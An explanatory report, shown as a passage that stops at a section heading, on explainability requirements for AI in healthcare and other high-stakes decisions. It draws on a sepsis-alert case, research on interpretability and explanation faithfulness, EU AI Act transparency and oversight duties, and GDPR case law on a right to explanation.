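# Explainability requirements for AI and their limits in healthcare and other high-stakes decisions

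## What it means to explain an AI decision, and who asks for it

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. Lawmakers increasingly require it of systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment, and a branch of computer science has emerged to develop ways of providing it. There is less agreement on what would meet such a requirement. Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. Asking who wants an explanation and what they plan to do with it clears up some of the confusion.

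Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. After a flag, the hospital's protocol called for intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, the nurse who examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were not keeping up, the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

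### Four people who ask why

Suppose the hospital bought this tool from a vendor, and the woman, her doctor, the hospital's safety committee and a regulator all want to know why it flagged her. The sepsis case fits the argument in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom, because people in different roles have different goals.

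The doctor wants a reason to act, and she wants it within minutes. If she knows that low blood pressure set off the flag, she can weigh that against the patient's failing kidneys. If she sees only a red icon, she must either assess the patient from scratch or trust the alert. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American about a chest sensor whose alerts reported changes in vital signs without giving specifics. "To understand something, I have to know why," she said.

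The patient wants grounds to contest what happened to her, and her question is about both the score and the people who acted on it. Clinicians have little control over how such a system reaches its advice and little insight into it, so Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, think it reasonable for a patient to want to know why clinicians followed that advice. According to Lipton, an explanation for this purpose would need to present clear reasoning from falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. One such claim is "The record listed no kidney disease," which the patient can prove wrong.

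The safety committee wants evidence of how often the flag is right and for which patients it goes wrong, and may have no particular interest in this woman. Duke University's health system built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that roughly one in five patients above the tool's high-risk threshold had sepsis or was about to develop it. A committee can accept that rate if an alarm only leads a nurse to phone a doctor, which is how Duke used the tool, but could hardly accept it if every alarm led to intravenous fluids. Committees also have reason to check a tool's accuracy themselves, since many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic that later evaluations found substantially less accurate than marketed.

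The regulator arrives months later and wants a record of who was responsible: what data went in, what score came out, who saw it and who ordered the fluids. Tomsett and colleagues note that, for this kind of examiner, the system has to store its outputs with their explanations, or be able to regenerate exactly the explanation it gave at the time. That can get expensive if the model keeps changing. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formal documentation regulators and auditors need may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

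These purposes can also conflict. A lender may worry that applicants who understand its scoring model will game it, and a vendor may restrict what outsiders see to protect its intellectual property. The roles are not always clear either. Tomsett and colleagues could not fully agree whether the person making a treatment decision is the doctor, who chooses the advice, or the patient, who accepts it.

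### How a model turns a record into a score

A predictive model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past cases. For sepsis, developers collect the records of earlier patients, mark those who developed the condition, and run a training procedure that adjusts the formula until its scores match the known outcomes as closely as possible. In a simple and common form, logistic regression, the formula looks like this:

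risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is an input, such as heart rate or temperature. Each w is the weight learned for that input during training, and b sets the baseline. The outer part converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With only a handful of inputs, a person could reproduce any score with a calculator.

Sepsis Watch estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Its developers used more than 32 million data points from one hospital. Every hour, the model takes in the patient's medical history and all the vital signs and laboratory results so far. A Gaussian process estimates values between measurements, which staff take at irregular times. A recurrent neural network then processes the resulting series in order, keeping a running internal summary, and produces the risk score. Patients who score above 60% appear in red on a nurse's tablet.

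Developers can inspect every number in this arithmetic, but a large network has a great many weights. Nearly all of them affect every score, and hardly any stands for something a doctor would recognise, like "failing kidneys". Sendak and colleagues say that users cannot contemplate the whole model or reliably understand how its inputs relate to its outputs. This makes it a black-box model, one whose route from input to output people cannot follow. Even a short formula is a black box to the hospital that bought it if the vendor keeps it confidential.

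### Transparency, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Transparency means that information about a system is available, such as its purpose, data, performance and limits. It need not include reasons for any single output. The Duke team wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet for clinicians, modelled partly on drug labels. The sheet explains that the model predicts whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. It also reports how well the model did in testing and warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. It states that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for high scores. A safety committee could find much of the information it needs in this sheet, but the woman's doctor could not learn from it why the tool flagged her.

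An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. For example, a scorecard might give one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and confusion, and flag any patient who reaches two points. When it flagged a patient, the doctor would see which signs earned the points. She would also see that the card leaves out kidney function, which is what she most needs to know in this case.

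A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black-box model's output after the model has been built, without changing the model. It can be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the score. For an X-ray, it can be a saliency map, which shows those shares as a heat map over the image. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output, for example that the tool would not have flagged a patient if her blood pressure had been normal. Some systems point to similar past patients or use a second model to write a justification.

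Lipton draws the line between the last two approaches with a pair of questions. One is "how does the model work?" The other is "what else can the model tell me?", and post-hoc explanations belong there. He uses "transparency" for the first, which is narrower than the sense above, and divides it into three levels:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation.
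- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. For deep neural networks there was no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

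A model can be transparent at one level and not at another, so its type alone doesn't determine whether it is transparent. A scorecard with four hundred lines is not simulatable, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Even when a model is decomposable, its individual weights can mislead. The weight that a linear model gives vaccination when predicting flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so someone reading only that weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

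Researchers disagree about whether explaining a black-box model afterwards is good enough for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build interpretable models from the start, and expects attempts to explain black boxes to perpetuate bad practice. Lipton is more open to explaining opaque models afterwards, since this doesn't reduce predictive performance. He worries that doctors' demand for transparent models could in some cases be a concession to institutional bias against new methods, to the detriment of patients. The choice depends heavily on how much less accurate an interpretable model would be.

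### One output or the whole model

Researchers also distinguish local explanation, which covers one output, from global explanation, which covers the whole model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sorts methods this way. The doctor and the patient need a local explanation of why the tool flagged this woman at this hour. The committee wants to know how the tool treats dialysis patients in general, so it needs a global explanation. An attribution showing that blood pressure drove one woman's score will not answer the committee's question.

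The short scorecard is enough to answer both questions, because the rule that flagged her is the whole model. A local explanation of a black box may not apply far beyond the case it explains. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can yield a very different saliency map. Local explanations for each patient may therefore never show how the model works as a whole.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

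Suppose the vendor's software attributes the flag mainly to low blood pressure. Most doctors would accept this, because low blood pressure is a familiar sign of sepsis. But the model may have relied on something else, such as the fact that someone had already ordered a particular blood test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. Humans offer this kind of explanation too. Lipton cites officials who attributed admissions decisions to virtues like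 "leadership", which often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need an explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions doesn't test faithfulness either, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a text-reading tool highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, trust the right answers more, and perform better, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A doctor who only wants to know when to rely on the tool might be happy with these highlights. They would be useless to a patient trying to contest a decision, since she would be arguing against reasons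 that played no part in it.

Complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Their distinction is still in use, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

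### Accountability

A regulator could have a perfectly faithful explanation and still not know who has to answer for the fluids. That is a question of accountability, which Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025) states in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds standards for judging the conduct and a defined process for calling the actor to explain, and holds that the accountability relationship exists only when all the elements are in place.

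The sepsis case involves several such relationships at once. The doctor answers to the patient and to a professional body for the treatment, the hospital answers to the regulator for a protocol that turns flags into orders, and the vendor answers to the hospital for the tool. With so many contributors, it can become impossible to attribute the harm to anyone. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, discusses this as the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Duke's governance committee brought together leaders from nursing, medicine, information technology and the innovation team. The developers relied on an ethics review and on the treating clinicians to look after patients' interests.

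People disagree about how much justifying a clinical decision depends on explaining the model. Sendak and colleagues point out that doctors routinely act on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work. They know the error rates, and regulators check the laboratories. On this view, clinicians need to explain their decision but not the model's output. Nurses at Duke began opening the patient's chart before they phoned the doctor, so that they could present the full clinical picture and answer questions. Putting together that justification from the chart and their own training took real work.

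Staff on a busy ward may skip that work. Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma for clinicians who have the final say over a system's advice. They can form their own opinion every time, in which case the system adds little, or they can accept the advice blindly. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, uses a definition from earlier research in which automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead staff to follow a wrong prompt, as Hart would have done by giving the fluids, or to miss a sick patient because no prompt appeared.

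Hospital rules can produce the first kind of error without any bias. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports another of Beebe's experiences, with a sepsis alert that she was sure had failed to account for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override. A nurse in that position may have to act on an alert she completely distrusts, and a better explanation would help her only if it helped her persuade the physician.

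## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices and systems for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. If a European hospital bought a sepsis tool like the one in Nevada, the vendor would be the provider and the hospital the deployer. A hospital that builds and uses its own tool, as Duke did, is both provider and deployer.

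None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers are still deciding whether medical devices should remain subject to these duties. But the tools that hospitals will be buying in 2028 are in development now, so the wording already matters to their designers.

### What the provider hands over

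The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in its online edition of the act, has the wording in force since July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. For a sepsis tool, the instructions would cover:

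- who the provider is and what the tool is for
- how accurate it is, by which metrics, and what could change that accuracy
- foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- how it performs for particular groups of patients, "when appropriate"
- what input data it needs, or other relevant facts about the training and test data, also "when appropriate"
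- the human oversight measures, including technical measures that help staff interpret the output
- how to collect, store and read the logs, where relevant

Two more items address explanation, both qualified by "where applicable". Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

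Duke's Model Facts sheet already provides some of this information. But if a hospital's safety committee wants to know how often the tool is wrong about dialysis patients, the provider must provide that figure only "when appropriate", and the article doesn't specify who decides when that is.

The fullest account of the model is written for authorities and assessors, who use it to check compliance. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up this technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, it must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system optimises for. It must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the output. The act gives hospitals and patients no general right to read the documentation. Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations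 of providers and deployers* reproduces, also requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before marketing it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can later trace malfunctions and monitor how it performs. The regulator in the sepsis case would ask for this log. However, the article does not expressly require the log to include the explanation shown to a clinician, which Tomsett and colleagues thought an examiner would need.

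### Oversight by people

The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

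- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The Act's mention of automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into product law. It requires only that providers enable staff to "remain aware" of the tendency, which a provider might try to satisfy with an on-screen warning and a page in the training materials. Staff who are aware of the bias can still be subject to it, and whether explanations help them resist it has to be judged from the trials with clinicians.

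The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must use the system according to the instructions, monitor it in use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.

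These duties would not necessarily have helped Melissa Beebe, the nurse who needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard the output, and Article 26 requires that the overseer have authority, but neither requires the overseer to be the nurse at the bedside. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so a hospital could name the physician on duty as overseer and keep its protocol unchanged. The act would then guarantee that someone can override the alert, but the nurse, who is most likely to notice a mistake, would still need the physician's approval.

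The hospital must also keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a patient complains a year later, the logs may be gone unless the hospital decided that a medical tool calls for a longer period or national rules about medical records required one.

A related duty in Article 4 has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires them only to take measures to support its development.

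### Does Article 13 require an explanation?

A vendor might supply a neural network for sepsis alerts with thorough instructions but no explanations of individual alerts. Whether that satisfies Article 13 depends largely on the meaning of "interpret", which the act does not define.

Interpreting a score can mean knowing what it stands for. Few of Duke's high-risk patients turned out to have sepsis, so a doctor who read a score of 62% as the patient's chance of having it would be badly wrong. A sentence in the instructions could correct that mistake. Interpreting a score can also mean knowing why a particular patient got it, which general instructions can't explain.

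Article 13 offers little support for a duty to use an interpretable model, as Rudin would prefer. It calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", which implies that transparency will differ between systems. Article 14 also refers to interpretation tools and methods, which would be of little use if staff could read every model directly.

The case for a duty to supply post-hoc explanations is better. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and the instructions must describe the technical measures that help them do so. Unlike the two items on explanation, the second requirement is not qualified by "where applicable". A patient's lawyer could argue that a bare score gives an overseer nothing to interpret, and that methods for computing feature attributions are widely available. But the vendor has good answers. The duty to describe technical measures covers those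 "put in place", so it may not require anyone to create them, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example. If the network has no built-in ability to explain its output, the vendor can also say that Article 13(3)(b)(iv) is not applicable.

Good documentation fits the wording of Article 13 best as a minimum requirement. It may not always be enough, because the article requires sufficient transparency for the provider and the deployer to meet their obligations under Section 3 of the same chapter. For a hospital, these are mainly the duties in Article 26, such as competent oversight and monitoring. If its staff could not oversee a particular tool without seeing the reasons for individual alerts, the tool would not be sufficiently transparent, however good its manual. Documentation could therefore be enough for one tool but not for another that uses the same kind of network.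 The nurse in Nevada noticed a dialysis catheter without needing an explanation of the model, but someone overseeing an image classifier has much less to go on when it flags a lesion no radiologist can see.

Article 13's test barely covers patients. Their right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a different chapter, so a provider could plausibly meet Article 13 without designing anything to help a hospital explain a decision to them.

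The act also does not expressly require explanations to be faithful. If a vendor chooses to include feature attributions, the closest requirement is that instructions be "correct". The vendor would arguably break this rule if it described an attribution as the model's actual reasoning when tests showed otherwise, but probably not if it called the attribution "supporting information".

### Standards and guidelines that could settle the question

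Normally, much of this detail would come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard for Article 13 could specify, for instance, what counts as a sufficient interpretation aid for a system that scores individual patients. The standards are late, and the Parliament and Council gave this as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

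The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the duties to when standards became available. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which the law firm Paul, Weiss notes will now apply whether or not the standards are ready. If they are not ready, each vendor, together with whoever assesses its product, would have to decide what "sufficiently transparent" means, and vendors of similar tools could reach different answers.

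Commission guidelines have not yet filled the gap. The Transparency Guidelines of July 2026 concern Article 50, which covers matters like telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and marking AI-generated content. A second set, still in draft that month, concerns which systems count as high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts the final version in August 2027. Guidelines on applying the act alongside product law are due by the same month. They are meant to help a device maker handle AI risks within its existing risk and quality management, so they may include little about what a clinician should see on the screen.

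### Two routes to high-risk status

Health software can become high-risk through Annex I, which lists EU product laws, or through Annex III, which lists uses.

Annex I includes the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory and other diagnostic tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR). An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products before they go on sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision support software, need a notified body. The few exceptions include certain devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, which their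 makers certify themselves.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" so that an AI feature meant only for convenience or efficiency does not count as one merely because it is part of a medical device. It does count if its failure would endanger someone. According to Paul, Weiss, under the draft guidelines a provider cannot avoid this classification with a label like "performance optimiser" if a realistic failure could cause physical harm.

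Annex III covers AI systems based on their use, whether or not they are regulated products. In health, the listed uses include emergency patient triage, decisions about eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. A provider can declare that its Annex III system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and performs only a limited function, such as a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot use this exception, and EU data protection law counts automated predictions about an individual's health as profiling. A triage tool that scores each patient would therefore have trouble qualifying.

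Intended purpose is central to this route. Under the draft guidelines, a blanket clause prohibiting high-risk uses doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's marketing or documentation makes those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a general chatbot could be classified as high-risk if its vendor advertises it to emergency departments.

Some tools will fall under both annexes. A sepsis model is probably a medical device, and if an emergency department uses it to decide whom to treat first, it may also be a triage system. Under the Digital Omnibus, the provider of such a tool follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

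The route also affects what patients learn. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, but only for Annex III systems. The article therefore gives this right to an applicant for health insurance but not to a patient whose treatment follows an alert from an ordinary AI medical device.

### The new dates, and the systems that escape them

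The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Many tools may still operate outside the rules for years after these dates. Article 111(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the duties begin. The act will apply to their operators only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. "Operators" includes deployers, so a hospital using an older tool would also be free of its Article 26 duties.

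The exemption also covers new sales because, as the Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus, it applies to the type and model of a system. A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of its sepsis tool in July 2028 can keep selling the same model without additional obligations, provided the design remains unchanged. A hospital that buys the tool in 2030 might therefore get no Article 13 instructions with it.

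This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid changing the design. That could be a problem for clinical models, which may need retraining to stay accurate as patients and treatments change. Article 111(2) does not specify whether retraining on new data is a significant change in design. The explanation in the Omnibus is little help, because systems keep their protection while their design "remains unchanged" and lose it after "any significant change", which leaves the status of small updates unclear.

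Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Article 111(2) does not specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority, which could matter a great deal in countries where the state runs most hospitals.

### Should medical devices stay under the act?

Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I have to meet the high-risk duties directly, but almost none of the act applies to products under the laws in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole law, shows that only the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and the final provisions in Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products, along with the articles on regulatory test environments under certain conditions.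 Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply to these products. Lawmakers are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws over time.

Medical devices are in Section A. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023, 16 December 2025) would move them to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. The European Parliament took up the same idea in its March 2026 negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus.

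MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, supported the move. Writing on its behalf in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argued that the MDR already requires software that detects cancer in tissue samples to demonstrate clinical validity and undergo surveillance after sale. In Olbrechts's view, a separate procedure for the software's AI component would duplicate this "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". Olbrechts also argued that device specialists should assess the device and its risk to the patient together because the two are inseparable, and that the duties on transparency and human oversight would survive in full inside device law.

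Health Action International, a health advocacy group, opposed it in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). The group objected that the safeguards would then depend on future Commission acts and standards, with no guarantee of when these would come or what they would contain. It also argued that device law covers safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data, lack of transparency or unequal results between groups of patients. It added that device law focuses on manufacturers and places no comparable duties on the hospitals that use AI, and that spreading AI rules over many product laws would fragment them without making them simpler.

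Health Action International wanted devices to stay in Section A because patients need protection now, but this argument is weaker since the Omnibus delayed that protection to August 2028 for Section A devices as well. The opposing complaint about duplicate procedures was always somewhat overstated, because the act lets manufacturers include AI checks in the risk and quality management they already run for device law, and a notified body can cover both in one assessment. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device makers may skip duties in the act because product law already provides equivalent protection.

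The objection about hospitals is harder to answer. The German Medical Association (2026), which broadly supports the reform of device law, points out that the MDR has no concept of a deployer. Under the proposal, the Commission would have to "take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it writes AI rules for devices. That section contains Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore reproduce every duty of the manufacturer and still leave out the hospital's duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer with authority to act. The association wants the law to say "include" instead of "take into account", and to name human oversight and deployer duties explicitly. It also asks that devices leave Section A only once the replacement rules are in effect. Olbrechts also worries about a gap, calling the transition risk "real",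 and concedes that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects much of the act's substance to reappear in device law anyway.

The Omnibus deal that negotiators reached in early May 2026 moved only machinery to Section B, which was less than Parliament wanted. Equivalent safety rules for machinery are due by August 2028 to avoid a gap. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over for machinery omits Article 26, which suggests that the German doctors' concern is plausible. In its *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), MedTech Europe noted that the deal had no separate approach for medical technology and looked to the reform of device law as the next opportunity.

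Parliament's public health committee approved its version of that reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely retains the Commission's proposal. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form. The association has an interest in the outcome, since some of its members work as notified bodies. Member states adopted their position in the Council on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticised it for lowering AI safety requirements. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a final text. If it includes the move and takes effect before August 2028, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will never have applied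 to devices that are high-risk only through Annex I.

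## The EU right to an explanation for the person affected

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act protect patients indirectly, through what vendors tell hospitals and how hospitals supervise their tools. A patient who wants an explanation of her own case has to rely on other provisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives her a fairly strong right to one, but mainly when software makes the decision without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision, but only for certain uses of AI, which do not include most medical devices.

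### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

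The rule is stricter for sensitive data, which include health data. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or such a law to let software alone decide on treatment.

Under Articles 13 to 15, the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process someone's data) must tell her about automated decision-making of this kind and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to volunteer this information, and Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for it. None of these articles contains the word "explanation". Recital 71 does, but recitals only help courts to interpret a law and create no rights by themselves.

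Scholars disagreed about what followed from this. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished an account of how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision, and thought the GDPR guaranteed only the first. A controller has to provide the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same words. They also pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital.

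Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, in the sense that she can use it to exercise her rights. They also doubted that an explanation of how a model works in general can be separated from the reasons for a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who understands its logic can work out why her inputs led to her result. This argument is convincing for a short scorecard but less so for a neural network, because any general description that a patient could follow would be far too coarse for her to work out her own score.

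### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU first had to settle whose decision needs explaining. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank alone had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this argument, she could have had trouble getting an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

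The Court held that the score itself can be the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) concludes that Article 22 now covers some partly automated decisions, because one fully automated step is enough if it plays a determining role.

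It is uncertain how far this extends to hospitals, since the case concerned contracts and a separate scoring company. If a European hospital had the override rule that Melissa Beebe worked under, a lawyer could argue that the alert determined the treatment. The argument would be much weaker at a hospital like Duke, where an alert only led a nurse to phone a doctor.

### What the controller has to explain

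In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much a person can learn about an automated decision, a question *SCHUFA* had left open. A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

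An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this reply was inadequate. The city authority in charge of enforcement then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert's list included:

- the data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
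- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check these answers, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result. This settled the scholars' dispute largely in favour of Selbst and Powles, and for a similar reason, that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which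 of her data it used, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. For a credit profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

The words "actually applied" are the closest these rules come to requiring faithfulness. A hospital that gave a patient a plausible but unfaithful attribution would not be describing the procedure actually applied. However, the Court did not consider post-hoc methods, or specify how closely an explanation must match the model or how anyone would prove a mismatch.

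The Vienna court feared that controllers could give false explanations without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not give CK a general right to the material she would need to check the explanation. It noted that she could already verify her own personal data through the right of access, and it required the agency to explain why its two results differed. CK could spot the problem because she had both a good score and a refusal, but a patient who receives a single plausible explanation has no such discrepancy to notice.

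### Trade secrets

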